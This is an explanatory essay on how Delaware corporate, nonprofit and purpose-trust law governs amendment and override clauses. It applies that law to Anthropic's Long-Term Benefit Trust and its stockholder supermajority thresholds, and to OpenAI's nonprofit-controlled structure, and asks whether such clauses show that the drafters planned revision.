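# Amendment and override clauses in AI lab governance, and whether they show that revision was intended

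## How an organisation's rules for changing its own rules work

Under ordinary corporate law, almost every American company can rewrite its own rules, and an AI lab could do so even if it had written nothing about amendment. Anthropic and OpenAI have each put a public mission into legal form, in corporate charters, bylaws and, in Anthropic's case, a trust. The same documents contain procedures for changing or removing those commitments. Whether the procedures prove that the commitments were provisional from the start, as some readers believe, depends partly on this general power to amend.

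An amendment clause sets out who may change a governing document and by what vote. It is also an override clause if it lets others change a safeguard without the consent of the body responsible for protecting that safeguard. If the document doesn't say how it can be changed, the law supplies a default rule. Drafters entrench a provision when they make it harder to change than it would be under the default rule.

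### The documents and their order of rank

A corporation begins when its incorporators file a certificate of incorporation, usually called the charter, with a state official. Both labs incorporated in Delaware, as most large American companies do. Delaware's *General Corporation Law* requires the charter of a company with stock to state its name, purposes and classes of shares with their rights. The charter may also contain almost any rule about the powers of directors and stockholders that does not contradict state law.

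Bylaws hold the working rules, such as how the board calls meetings. They may not conflict with the law or the charter, so the statute ranks first, the charter second and the bylaws third. Bylaws are also easier to change than the charter. Once a company has sold stock, its stockholders can amend them, and the charter may also let the directors do so. Founders who want a safeguard to last therefore have good reason to put it in the charter.

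A stockholder agreement is a contract among some or all of the stockholders, often with the company as a party. It binds those who sign it, and its terms set out how it can be amended. It can require investors to vote their shares in a certain way, but it does not amend the charter.

When a trust holds stock in a company, the trust agreement governs how the trustees use their shares, while the company's charter determines what the shares can do. Someone could therefore make such a trust powerless without changing the trust agreement, by amending the charter to remove the shares' powers. Anthropic's outside lawyers closed that gap by giving both documents the same amendment process, as Morley, Berger and Simmerman explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*.

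A nonprofit corporation also files its charter in the same office, but it has no stock, so it has no stockholders whose votes could check the board.

### Amending the charter of a company with stock

Section 242 of the Delaware Code contains the default rule for amending a corporation's charter. The board of directors first adopts a resolution that sets out the amendment and declares it advisable. Holders of a majority of the outstanding stock entitled to vote on the amendment must then approve it. Because the majority is measured against all of that stock, not just the votes cast, not voting has the same effect as voting no. The company then files the amendment with the state. A few routine changes, such as a new company name, need no stockholder vote.

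Only the board can propose a charter amendment, and a stockholder majority must approve it. As Open Casebook puts it, a charter is not a "forever" contract. The statute lets a corporation amend its charter "in any and as many respects as may be desired", expressly including its purposes, as long as the new text would have been lawful in an original charter. A charter with no amendment clause can still be amended.

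Some amendments also need a class vote, a separate vote in which the holders of one class of stock can block a change even when the other stockholders outnumber them. Section 242 gives a class this vote, whatever the charter provides, if the amendment would alter the "powers, preferences, or special rights" of its shares for the worse. A class also votes separately on changes to the par value of its shares or to how many of them the company may issue, though the charter can waive the vote on how many may be issued.

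The veto does not cover every change to the charter. Fox Corporation has Class B shares with one vote each and Class A shares with almost no voting rights. In 2022 its board proposed to shield the company's officers from paying damages for breaches of their duty of care. The Delaware Supreme Court held in 2024 that the change did not alter any power, preference or special right of the Class A stock, so its holders had no separate vote. On that reasoning, a trust whose special shares elect directors can veto a proposal to take that power away, but it cannot veto a change to the company's purpose unless the charter grants it that right.

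Drafters can also avoid the veto. Delaware law lets a charter provision depend on outside facts, including an action "by any person or body". A charter could therefore provide that a class's special rights end on a stated vote of the other stockholders. Rights that end on their own terms arguably need no amendment, and so no class vote. Such an override clause could be stricter than the default rule by requiring far more than a majority of the other stockholders, but it would also be looser because it removes a veto the special class would otherwise have had.

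### Supermajorities

A charter may require more than the statutory vote for any corporate action. A required share above one half, such as 75%, is called a supermajority. Under section 242, a provision that requires a greater vote can be altered or repealed only by that same vote, so removing a 75% requirement takes a 75% vote. Otherwise, a bare majority could repeal the requirement and then take the action it restricted.

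The protection covers only the actions that the clause names, so a company may be able to reach a similar result in another way. The Delaware Court of Chancery, which handles the state's corporate disputes, heard a case about a company whose charter required two-thirds of the voting power for amendments. The board proposed to convert the company into a Nevada corporation, which by statute requires only a majority of the outstanding shares, and the chief executive controlled about 49% of the votes. A careful drafter names mergers and conversions in the clause so that a court doesn't have to decide whether it covers them.

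A small example shows how the rules differ. A company has 1,000 shares with one vote each. Investors and employees hold the 900 Class A shares, and a trust holds the 100 Class B shares, which also elect two of the five directors. The board proposes to delete the company's public mission from the charter, a change that affects no right specific to either class. Holders of 800 Class A shares vote yes, holders of the other 100 do not vote, and the trust votes no.

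| Rule in the charter | Votes needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None (default rule) | 501 of 1,000 | Passes with 800 |
| 75% of all shares | 750 of 1,000 | Passes with 800 |
| Default rule plus a Class B veto | 501 of 1,000, and 51 of the 100 Class B shares | Fails: no Class B votes in favour |

If only 700 Class A shares had voted yes, the 75% rule would have stopped the amendment, but the default rule would not have. The 75% rule makes change harder, but it does not let the trust block a change alone. With a tenth of the votes, the trust could block an amendment that all other stockholders support only if the threshold were above 90%. With the class veto, the trust can block such an amendment whatever the threshold. If the board had proposed ending the trust's power to elect directors, the statute would have given the trust a class vote even without a clause in the charter.

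### Public benefit corporations

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of the people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit stated in its charter. Under the current Delaware Code, directors owe no duty to the people who stand to gain from the public benefit. Only stockholders can sue over the balancing, and they must together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less.

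Giving up PBC status was once harder than making an ordinary charter amendment. The Delaware Code's *Certain amendments and mergers; votes required; appraisal rights* (2019) required a vote of two-thirds of the outstanding stock to delete or change the public benefit in a PBC's charter. It set the same threshold for a merger that would leave stockholders with shares in a company without that commitment, so a PBC could not avoid the vote by merging. In July 2020 Delaware lowered the threshold to a majority, both for becoming a PBC and for ceasing to be one (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2020). The statute no longer requires a special vote, and section 242 applies as it would to any other charter clause. Anthropic's PBC and OpenAI's both date from after the change, so PBC status alone entrenches neither company's mission. Any further protection has to come from the charter or from whoever holds the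 votes.

### Nonprofits without members

The rule for a nonprofit is much shorter. Its governing body, normally a board of directors, adopts a resolution proposing the amendment, and the corporation files it if a majority of the whole body votes in favour. The charter may also require a vote by any voting members. Without that requirement, the directors who propose the change also approve it.

In *Chen v. Taipei American School Foundation* (2023), the Delaware Court of Chancery described a nonprofit that runs a private school and counts every pupil's parents as members. Its board amended the charter and bylaws at least five times between 2013 and 2020, and in 2019 it removed the parents' right to vote on the bylaws. A parent sued. The court let the claim go forward because the statute leaves the power over bylaws with the members "entitled to vote", and the parents could still vote for directors.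 The parents' protection came from the statute because the board could change the charter and bylaws.

### Purpose trusts

In an ordinary trust, trustees hold property for beneficiaries, who can go to court if the trustees neglect them. A purpose trust has a goal and need not have beneficiaries. Section 3556 of title 12 of the Delaware Code makes such a trust valid if its purpose is possible to attain, even when that purpose is not charitable.

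Someone must still be able to hold the trustees to the purpose. The trust's terms can appoint that person, whom the statute has called an enforcer since the Delaware General Assembly's *House Bill No. 103* took effect in August 2025. If the terms appoint nobody, or the last person appointed can no longer serve, the Court of Chancery can choose one. A person with an interest in the purpose may ask the court to appoint or remove an enforcer, but an interest shared with the general public is not enough. The terms may also give one person the exclusive right to enforce the trust. The act applies to trusts "whenever created", and so to Anthropic's. Another section of the Delaware Code (2025) also lets the settlor, whoever set up the trust, sue to enforce it.

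The trust's purpose is harder to change than a company's. Under the Delaware Code's *Trusts* chapter, only a statutory procedure for modification by consent or the Court of Chancery can alter or eliminate it. The court acts when the purpose has become unlawful or the trust no longer serves a purpose, and it must then stay consistent with the settlor's aims unless the trust's terms direct otherwise. These rules protect the trust's purpose but not the powers of any shares the trust holds, which depend on the company's charter.

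### Charitable assets and the attorney general

The public that a charity serves is usually too large and scattered to police it, so in the United States each state's attorney general, its chief legal officer, does so. *Protection and Regulation of Nonprofits and Charitable Assets* (Carlson and Calder, 2018) traces the role to England, where courts began to enforce charitable trusts in the fifteenth century and the attorney general gradually became their main guardian. It reports that in most American states only the attorney general has the power and standing to act against misuse of charitable funds or self-dealing by directors. Many states also require advance notice of a merger or a sale of significant assets. An attorney general can bring abuses before a court but cannot run a charity's daily affairs.

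This supervision rests on common law and statute, which override any charter or bylaw, so a nonprofit's board cannot remove it by amending those documents. A board that follows every step for changing its charter can still be held accountable for what happens to the assets.

*In the Matter of The Stephen A. Marks Foundation, Inc* (2026) shows the attorney general's role on a small scale. The foundation had no members, and after its only director died, the director's widow asked the Court of Chancery to confirm her own election as director and to backdate it. The attorney general accepted her as a director but opposed the backdating. The magistrate recommended refusing the request and noted the attorney general's long-standing duty under Delaware law to protect the beneficiaries of charities.

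### The two labs

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation whose charter commits it to developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, for humanity's long-term benefit. In 2023 it created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a purpose trust whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The trust holds a special class of shares, Class T stock, that lets it elect some of the board's directors, and that number was to grow to a majority. Anthropic also described "failsafe" provisions, under which a large enough supermajority of the other stockholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent.

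OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit with the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity. It later added a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control, and in October 2025 it turned that company into a PBC. The nonprofit appoints and can remove the PBC's directors through its own special class of stock, Class N. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the state's attorney general represents the nonprofit's beneficiaries, "all of humanity". California's attorney general also has a supervisory role because, according to the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, California law extends to nonprofits from other states that do business or hold assets there.

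## What an amendment clause can show about its drafters' expectations

Some readers take the two labs' amendment procedures as proof that the founders never meant the safeguards to last. This reading relies on four premises.

1. The drafters were expert and chose the terms.
2. They included a way out.
3. They could have omitted it or made it harder to use.
4. People who mean to bind themselves do not keep a way out.
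5. So the drafters expected revision.

"The founders expected revision" can mean that they thought it might happen, as a family that insures its house thinks a fire might, or that they planned it. A critic who accuses them of bad faith has to show that they planned it.

### Possible, foreseen and planned revision

Revision is possible if the document, read together with the law that governs it, permits the change. Drafters foresee revision if they write the clause with circumstances in mind that might lead someone to want the change. They plan revision if, when they sign, they intend the change to happen. Anyone who plans a change has also foreseen it, but people foresee many changes that they do not plan and may hope to avoid.

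Many Delaware charters contain a stock sentence reserving the company's right to amend any provision as the statute allows. It shows only that revision is possible, and section 242 would permit amendment without it. Anthropic's failsafe, which lets a supermajority of stockholders act without the trustees, shows that revision was foreseen. Morley and colleagues, who drafted it, describe it as protection for stockholders against the trustees' actions, so someone had considered that trustees might do things stockholders would want to undo. The same charter also sets out a planned change to the board, so the drafters' intent does not have to be inferred. The trust was to elect one of five directors at first, then two, then three, as time passed or the company reached fundraising milestones.

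The framers of some constitutions scheduled occasions for revision but left open whether anything would change. The social scientist Jon Elster gives two examples in *Ulises revisitado*, an essay on constitutions as self-restraint. Pennsylvania's constitution of 1776 called for the election of a Council of Censors every seven years, and the council could propose amendments to a special convention. Poland's constitution of 1791 called for an extraordinary constitutional assembly every 25 years, but the constitution stayed in force for only two.

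### Who chose the terms, and who can use the way out

Anthropic's drafters were evidently experts, and a team with their expertise would not leave an override in a charter by accident. A Yale law professor and two partners at a leading corporate law firm designed the trust, working with Noah Feldman and Seth Berman of Harvard Law School and the consultancy Ethical Compass Advisors.

It is harder to say whether "the drafters" chose the terms of a charter negotiated with investors, because such a charter has several authors who want different things. Elster (1995), in *Forces and Mechanisms in the Constitution-Making Process*, treats a constitution as a collective choice. Explaining one means asking what each maker wanted, what each believed the institutions would do, and how the assembly combined those views under the constraints it faced. The same questions apply to a company, where founders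 may accept an override as a condition of investment and hope that nobody uses it.

The two sides may have different expectations. In *Agreeing Now to Agree Later* (2004), the economists Oliver Hart and John Moore mention a theory from the legal scholar Omri Ben-Shahar, in which parties with different beliefs about the future leave a term open to get past a deadlock. Under that theory, investors could sign a clause because they think they may need it, while founders sign it because they think the investors never will.

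The second premise, that the drafters included a way out, depends on who could use it. Anthropic's original documents let the trustees approve changes jointly with the stockholders or, for a time, with the directors. Only a supermajority of stockholders could make changes without the trustees. The founders could therefore use that route only if they held or could win enough votes.

Elster came to doubt that political actors bind themselves. *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) had interpreted some democratic institutions as self-restraint. In the *Preface and Acknowledgments* (2000) to a later book, Elster repeats a remark by the Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip that political actors "never try to bind themselves, only to bind others". Elster finds this too stark but nearer the truth than his own earlier view. One of his examples is the French constitution of 1791, which barred the king from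 bringing troops within about 59 kilometres of the legislature without its consent. The assembly that wrote the rule had felt threatened by royal troops two years earlier, and the king had no part in writing it. Elster also imagines an assembly in which 51% favour strong property rights but fear that they will soon be a minority. That majority can require a 67% vote for any later repeal.

Anthropic's trust is at least as good an example of restraining others as of self-restraint. Founders who give outside trustees the power to elect directors restrain future managers and investors as well as themselves, while an override restrains the trustees. The argument from amendment clauses depends on treating all these people as one person who makes a commitment and keeps a way out of it.

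### Why people who mean to bind themselves may keep a way out

If the drafters could have omitted the override or made it stricter, as in the third premise, then the conclusion depends on the fourth premise, that people who mean to bind themselves do not keep a way out.

The story of Ulysses seems to support it. He wanted to hear the Sirens, whose song lured sailors to their deaths, so he had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to ignore any later order to release him. The rope would not have protected him if he could have untied it. *Ulysses Unbound* (Elster, 2000) quotes Spinoza, who compared Ulysses to a king who tells his judges to apply the law even against his own commands.

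Most self-restraint leaves the restrained action possible. In *Ulises revisitado*, Elster sorts the devices that individuals use by whether they make an action impossible, penalize it or delay it. An addict can penalize a relapse by giving a clinic a signed confession to send to the licensing board if a drug test comes back positive. A saver can delay spending by putting money in an account with a long notice period. The saver wants to avoid withdrawing on impulse but still be able to withdraw, since some withdrawals may be sensible. Constitutions mostly use delays and supermajorities, which make change difficult without preventing it.

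People who sincerely want a restraint can still reject one that is too rigid. Norway once let people with drug problems enter a hospital voluntarily on the condition that they could not leave for three weeks. Elster points out that a patient who thought an emergency might come up at work could reasonably refuse, knowing that the staff would treat every plea to leave as an excuse. At the American constitutional convention of 1787, George Mason said he had a mortal hatred of paper money, but he would not vote to prohibit it because he could not foresee every emergency and thought the recent war could not have been fought under such a ban. His refusal does not show that he planned to print money.

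Elster's discussion of central banks comes closest to the design of Anthropic's trust. A government that controls the money supply is always tempted to create inflation, so it may hand monetary policy to an independent board. But the board could be disastrously rigid, or care more about its reputation among other central bankers than about the country. Elster suggests a constitutional provision that lets a supermajority of the legislature remove the board. Someone who wants the bank to be independent can also want that provision, in case the board fails.

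An override clause needs some way to separate good reasons for using it from bad ones. In *Ulysses Unbound*, an essay adapted from a lecture on self-binding, Pelc (2026) asks how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. Homer's sailors knew because their captain had named the danger in advance. When stockholders ask to remove a trust's powers, they may have discovered that the trustees are wrecking the company, or they may simply want higher returns. A supermajority requirement is a good test when the temptation affects only some of the voters, but a much worse one when all of them would profit from the same change, as stockholders in a valuable company often would. Elster makes a related point that constitutional framers may guard against sudden passions but should not be expected to guard against passions and interests that they hold permanently.

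### Incomplete contracts

Economists have a separate explanation for why careful people leave terms open. Contracts are incomplete because nobody can foresee or describe every possible situation. Hart (2017), in *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, says the critical question is who has the right to decide about whatever the contract leaves out. Hart calls this the residual control right. By the same reasoning, an amendment clause is partly a decision about who will handle what the founders could not foresee.

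Hart and Moore model a contract as a list of permitted outcomes. The parties rule out everything else and bargain later over which listed outcome to choose. The longer the list, the looser the contract. They conclude that a loose contract is worth having only when the parties are unsure which outcome will be best.

Their simplest example has a buyer who values an item at 20 and a seller whose cost is equally likely to be 10 or 16. A tight contract fixes the price at 10, so trade takes place only when the cost is 10, and the expected joint gain is ½ × 10 = 5. A loose contract allows any price from 10 to 16, so trade always takes place and the expected joint gain is ½ × 10 + ½ × 4 = 7. The parties to the loose contract leave room for a higher price because they do not know what the item will cost to make, not because either plans to raise the price.

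Hart describes a later model in which flexibility has a drawback, so it is worth having only if the expensive outcome is likely enough. If the contract allows prices up to 16 and the buyer pays 10, the seller feels short-changed by 6 and retaliates by doing slightly worse work, which costs the buyer some fraction θ of that 6. If π is the probability that the cost is 16, the flexible contract gives the buyer (10 − 6θ)(1 − π) + 4π, and a contract with the price fixed at 10 gives 10(1 − π). Flexibility is therefore better when 4π is greater than 6θ(1 − π). With an illustrative θ of 0.1, π must exceed about 13%.

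An observer who knew all this and saw the flexible contract could infer that the buyer put the chance of the expensive outcome above 13%, but not that the buyer thought it likely, let alone wanted it. The contract is therefore evidence only that the buyer foresaw revision.

The theory covers override clauses less well than ordinary amendment clauses. In Hart and Moore's model, buyer and seller must both accept any price set later, whereas an override lets one group change a safeguard even if the people who guard it object. Uncertainty about the future explains why founders would want documents that can be changed, but not why the trustees should lose their veto. Another reason is needed for that, such as Elster's worry about a guardian that goes wrong or the bargaining power of investors.

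### What a way out costs even when nobody uses it

Critics of the labs can accept all of this and reply that a safeguard the lab can amend or override is weaker from the first day. Incomplete-contract theory supports them. Hart gives the example of a power plant that could save on transport by building next to a coal mine. Once the plant is there, it depends on the mine, and the mine's owner can exploit any gap in the contract, for instance by supplying coal with a high ash content and charging extra for cleaner coal. Because the plant's owners foresee this, they may build at an equal distance from several mines instead and pay more for transport. The mine owner's power to exploit them then raises their costs even though it is never used.

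The same effect appears with the numbers in Hart and Moore's example. Suppose the buyer has to invest before the seller's cost is known. The buyer expects to gain 5 under the tight contract and 4.5 under the loose one. Under the loose contract, the buyer pays 15 when the cost is 10, because the two sides split the gain, and 16 when the cost is 16. A buyer whose investment costs 4.8 will therefore invest under the tight contract but not under the loose one, although the loose contract creates more value in total.

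Elster gives a similar example from China in the 1980s. After the government liberalised agriculture, farmers could not know whether the policy would last, and many spent their profits on luxuries instead of reinvesting them. The leaders may well have wanted to promise not to interfere, but they could not make the promise credible, because they held all the power and could not prevent themselves from using it.

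Staff who join an AI lab for its mission, or officials who regulate it lightly because they trust its trustees, have reason to rely on the trust less if they think investors can remove the trustees' powers, even if the investors never do so. Trustees who know that stockholders can override them may also consider this when deciding which disputes to pursue.

This is a strong criticism of an override as a safeguard, but much weaker evidence of what its drafters planned. Elster separates the question of what effects a constitutional restraint has from the question of whether its makers adopted it for those effects. He admits to having confused the two himself. *Ulysses and the Sirens* suggested that voters use fixed election dates to protect themselves against their own impulsiveness, and Elster later conceded that no electorate had ever done this. Inferring that drafters wanted a commitment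 to be weak because it is weak repeats the mistake.

Expert drafters know that an override makes a safeguard less credible, so if they include one, someone in the negotiations valued flexibility, or the investors' money, more than the lost credibility. That person may still have hoped that the safeguard would last for decades. Amendment clauses therefore show that revision was possible and reasonably support the claim that the drafters foresaw it, but showing that they planned it requires another kind of evidence.

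### Base rates

An amendment clause is weaker evidence that its drafters expected revision if drafters who sincerely mean their commitments often include one too. Almost every corporate charter can be amended, including those of companies whose founders would strongly object to a change of purpose. Contracts can also be revised. Moore and Hart (1988), in *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation*, build their analysis on the fact that two parties can rescind their contract and negotiate a new one, whatever revision procedure they wrote into it. According to Schmitz (2005), some economists argue that parties often cannot commit themselves not to renegotiate, while others propose legal changes that would let them do so.

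A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence supports or undermines a hypothesis. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. A ratio of 1 means the evidence should not change a reader's confidence in the hypothesis, and the further the ratio is from 1, the more the evidence should change it. To update, the reader multiplies their prior odds by the ratio.

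Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 30% chance that the drafters planned to loosen the safeguard and a 70% chance that they meant it to last. All the probabilities in the table are invented for illustration.

| Evidence | Probability if they planned to loosen it | Probability if they meant it to last | Likelihood ratio | The reader's 30% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The charter can be amended | 0.99 | 0.95 | 1.04 | 31% |
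| The charter cannot be amended | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 8% |
| An interested party can change the safeguard by a low vote | 0.6 | 0.15 | 4 | 63% |
| No such power exists | 0.4 | 0.85 | 0.47 | 17% |

The presence of an amendment clause changes the reader's estimate by only about one percentage point. An unamendable charter would be much stronger evidence of sincerity, but hardly anyone writes one. If an interested party can amend the charter by meeting a low threshold, the reader's estimate more than doubles, because on these numbers sincere drafters seldom accept such an arrangement.

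The most disputable number is the 0.15, the assumed share of sincere founders who would agree to a low threshold. Sincere founders who need money will often agree to one if investors routinely insist on it. If half of them do, the ratio falls from 4 to 1.2, and the reader's final probability is 34% instead of 63%. A critic who relies on a suspicious clause therefore has to know what investors normally demanded from comparable companies at the time.

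The calculation also leaves out drafters who foresaw revision without planning it. Such drafters would write a failsafe more often than people who had never thought about the trustees misbehaving. A failsafe can therefore be good evidence of foresight and still do little to distinguish drafters who planned revision from those who only foresaw it.

### Features that separate one kind of drafter from another

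The existence of an amendment clause shows little about what its drafters expected, so the evidence has to come from its details. Six of these details help distinguish drafters who plan to loosen a safeguard from drafters who want it to last.

| Feature | More likely if they planned to loosen it | More likely if they meant it to last |
|---|---|---|
| Strictness | Easier to use than the default rule | Harder to use than the default rule |
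| Who holds the power | Those whom the safeguard restrains | Its guardians, or people outside the company |
| Who gains from using it | The holders of the power | Nobody with a vote on it |
| Direction over time | Change becomes easier | Change becomes harder |
| Trigger | None, so the holders can act at will | A stated event must happen first |
| Publicity | The terms stay private | The terms appear alongside the safeguard |

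How strict an amendment rule is depends on what it is compared with. Elster treats an amendment procedure stricter than the one for ordinary laws as one mark of a constitution, and names New Zealand, where an ordinary law can change the constitution, as the exception. Compared with Delaware's default of a simple majority, a 75% override is strict towards stockholders but loose towards a trust that loses its class vote, and a reader has to count both effects. A strict rule must also be protected from change by a weaker procedure. After 1989 a Polish statute required two-thirds of parliament to overrule the constitutional court, but parliament could change the statute by a simple majority, so Elster calls the supermajority essentially fictitious. Section 242 prevents this in Delaware charters.

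The people who hold an override power are often, but not always, the people who gain from it. Hungary's constitutional assembly of 1989–90 created a powerful court that could strike down parliament's laws, which Elster considers a real case of self-restraint. Romania's assembly in 1991 allowed its court's decisions to be rescinded, which makes a court a weaker check even if lawmakers never use the power. For a company, the combination to look for is an override held by people who would make money by removing the safeguard. Stockholders fit that description better than trustees with no financial stake, though stockholders are also the people a reckless trustee could harm.

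An amendment threshold that rises over time, as Anthropic's did, suits drafters who want the commitment to become harder to change as they learn how the trust works. It also makes the safeguard easiest to remove in its first years, so it is only modest evidence that the drafters did not plan to remove it early.

A trigger can show which circumstances the drafters had in mind. Hart cites a study of venture capital contracts by the economists Steven Kaplan and Per Strömberg, who found that investors often gain voting or board control if a start-up's earnings or net worth fall below a stated level. Such a term shows that the parties foresaw poor performance and agreed how to respond. An override without a trigger could be meant for an emergency that the drafters could not describe or a change that they preferred not to name.

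A secret override is suspicious because a promise attracts employees and goodwill only if people believe it. A drafter who plans to break the promise therefore has a reason to publish it and hide the override. Publicity can also restrain the use of a power. Norwegian law lets the government instruct the central bank but requires it to inform parliament, which Elster explains as a way to make interfering politically riskier. Experiments that Hart ran with Ernst Fehr and Christian Zehnder also support disclosure. Student buyers and sellers traded under either fixed or flexible prices, and sellers under flexible prices often punished buyers whose choices they resented, even though the contract allowed those choices. Flexible contracts worked better when buyers could explain in advance how they would set the price in each situation. A lab that publishes its override and says when it should be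 used gives outsiders a standard for judging any later use.

These features tend to occur together. A company that gives investors an override will probably set a threshold that investors can reach, so multiplying two likelihood ratios of 4 to get 16 counts much of the same evidence twice. A company may keep the terms private for the ordinary reason that it wants its investment agreements to stay confidential.

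### What a text permits and what its authors expected

To determine whether stockholders may remove a trust's powers, a lawyer starts with the text and the statute. In the Fox Corporation case, for example, the answer did not depend on whether anyone at the company had expected the amendment. Courts sometimes consider drafters' intentions when the wording is ambiguous, but they do so to settle what the wording permits.

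What the drafters expected is a historical question, and a lawyer's confirmation that the clause permits amendment is only a starting point. Useful evidence includes earlier drafts, the terms investors asked for, minutes, letters, and what the founders told employees. The drafters' beliefs matter even if they were mistaken. Elster makes this point about the American framers, many of whom thought the country was badly governed in the 1780s. Historians dispute whether they were right, but the belief helps explain the constitution either way. Similarly, if Anthropic's founders were convinced that no supermajority would ever form against the trust, they did not plan to use one, even if one could easily have formed.

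The drafters' account is therefore better evidence of what they expected than the clause is. Morley and colleagues attribute the flexible terms to the trust's novelty and report that Anthropic saw it as "a kind of modest experiment". People who run an experiment know that it may fail, so this directly supports the view that revision was foreseen. Morley and colleagues also mention the need for commitment and durability, which fits badly with a plan to dismantle the trust. However, they were describing their own work for a client, and lawyers in that position would be unlikely to disclose such a plan if one existed.

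Later use of an amendment clause is weaker evidence of its drafters' expectations than it seems. A company that amends its rules three years after writing them may be carrying out an old intention, or it may be responding to growth, new investors and changes in the law since then. Documents from the time of drafting can show which explanation is correct, which is usually unclear from the vote alone.

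## Anthropic's stockholder override as drafted in 2023

Two years before the Trust existed, Anthropic's investors had accepted the idea of an outside body that elects directors. Anthropic traces the Trust to 2021, when the documents for its Series A, an early investment round, provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee". The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023, and the company spent the time until then testing the legal design for weaknesses and choosing members. The Trust gained its power when the Series C round closed in 2023 and Anthropic amended its charter to create Class T stock, all of which went to the Trust. At the same time, the company created a board seat for Series C and later investors.

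Anthropic has also reworded the purpose that the Trust protects. Its earliest charter, from 2021, committed the company to developing AI "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Willison (2026) found this wording in copies that the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman had obtained from the State of Delaware. Later versions refer to "the long term benefit of humanity". The change may matter little in substance, but it shows that the company used its ordinary power of amendment early, and on its most basic commitment.

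### Three ways to amend the Trust

Morley and colleagues, the lawyers who drafted the arrangement, describe three ways to make a change that could materially alter the Trust or its rights:

- The trustees and the stockholders agree to it.
- The trustees and the directors agree to it, as long as the trustees cannot yet elect a majority of the directors.
- A supermajority of the stockholders approves it without the trustees.

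The time limit on agreements between trustees and directors is fairly clearly meant to stop the trustees from enlarging their own powers without the stockholders having a say, although the lawyers do not state this. Once the trustees choose most of the directors, they would be close to making such agreements with themselves.

These procedures also cover the main contracts between the Trust and the company. One contract gives the trustees access to company information, which Anthropic may withhold on some grounds, such as customer confidentiality. Amending that contract could weaken the Trust without changing its voting rights, so it makes sense to put the contracts under the same rules.

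Because section 242 also requires a stockholder vote, the trustees and directors could not complete a charter amendment of this kind on their own. They could use their joint power for the Trust Agreement and the contracts.

### The Transfer Approval Threshold

Neither Anthropic's announcement nor its lawyers gave the size of the supermajority. Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, a site that tracks the safety practices of AI companies, found the numbers in 2024 by obtaining the charter from Delaware. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* reproduces the definition of the "Transfer Approval Threshold", the vote required to change the charter's terms on Class T stock or its article on amendments. Stockholders can reach the threshold with either the stated share of each of three groups or a share of the total votes.

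| Route | Whose votes count | Before November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group route | Voting common stock held by the founders | More than 50% | At least 75% |
| Group route | Series A preferred stock | More than 50% | At least 50% |
| Group route | All other voting preferred stock | More than 50% | At least 75% |
| All-votes route | All stock with general voting rights | At least 75% | At least 85% |

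Both routes exclude non-voting preferred stock, and the all-votes route also excludes any votes that Class T stock might carry. As under the default rule, the percentages are of all outstanding stock, not just the votes cast. Every requirement rises in November 2025 except the one for Series A, which loosens very slightly because exactly half of that stock is then enough.

The date of the increase depended on how fast Anthropic raised money. The higher thresholds took effect one year after the "Final Phase-In Date", the date on which the Trust gained the right to elect a third director out of five. The Final Phase-In Date was the earlier of 24 May 2027 and eight months after the board determined that the company had raised $6 billion. Fundraising brought the Final Phase-In Date forward to November 2024. With slower fundraising, the lower thresholds could have lasted until May 2028.

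Anthropic's public description mentioned "sufficiently large supermajorities" that would increase as the Trust's power phased in. AI Lab Watch calls this description "odd and misleading" if it refers to these rules. Under the charter, the group route at first required three bare majorities. Winning three majorities at once is harder than winning one, but few people would call them supermajorities. No threshold rose during the phase-in. For a full year, the Trust was entitled to elect most of the board while stockholders could still use the lower thresholds.

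Anthropic amended the charter again before the increase took effect, but the March 2025 version sets the same figures for the later period: 75%, 50% and 75% of the three groups, or 85% of all votes.

The threshold protects the Trust's powers more directly than it protects the company's mission. According to AI Lab Watch's summary, it covers the Class T terms and the amendment article. The public benefit is in a separate article, which the summary does not list as covered.

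### Who could block an override

How hard it was to use the override depended on who held which shares, and outsiders could not find that out. Stein-Perlman tried to work it out from public information and gave up, partly because some Series C shares carried votes and others did not. A hypothetical company with 1,000 votes shows how the rules work.

| Holders | Votes | Votes needed to block the group route, before / from November 2025 | Can they block the all-votes route alone, before / from November 2025? |
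|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | 200 | 100 / 51 | No / Yes |
| Series A investors | 120 | 60 / 61 | No / No |
| Other voting preferred investors | 560 | 280 / 141 | Yes / Yes |
| Employees and others with voting common stock | 120 | No say in this route | No / No |
| Non-voting preferred investors | 0 | No say in this route | No / No |

Blocking the all-votes route takes 251 votes in the first period and 151 in the second. A group can stop an override only if it can block both routes.

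Investors cannot use the group route unless holders of most of the founders' voting stock join them, and from November 2025 they need holders of three-quarters of that stock. Founders with more shares have more influence on this test, and shares they have sold no longer count. If the founders in the example sold shares carrying 150 of their 200 votes, 26 votes would satisfy the founders' part of the test in the first period. The charter takes its definition of "Founders" from a private Voting Agreement, so an outsider could not tell whether someone who had left the company still counted as a founder.

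An override by the all-votes route can pass without the founders' support only if they hold few enough votes. In the example, everyone else has 800 votes. Before November 2025, that was enough to reach the required 750 even if every founder objected. The threshold then rose to 850, which gives these founders a veto over any override. Founders with more than 25% of the votes would have had that veto from the start, and founders with 15% or less would not have it even under the higher threshold.

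An override is much easier when founders and investors want the same thing. From November 2025, the group route in the example takes 630 votes (150 from founders, 60 from Series A and 420 from the other preferred investors), compared with 850 by the all-votes route. In the first period the three majorities add up to only 443 votes, although a charter amendment would still need the statutory majority of 501. The override is therefore mainly a power that founders and investors can use together against the trustees. The founders kept an important role in the terms for the 2026 public offering, which let them and the employees together overrule the Trust (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*).

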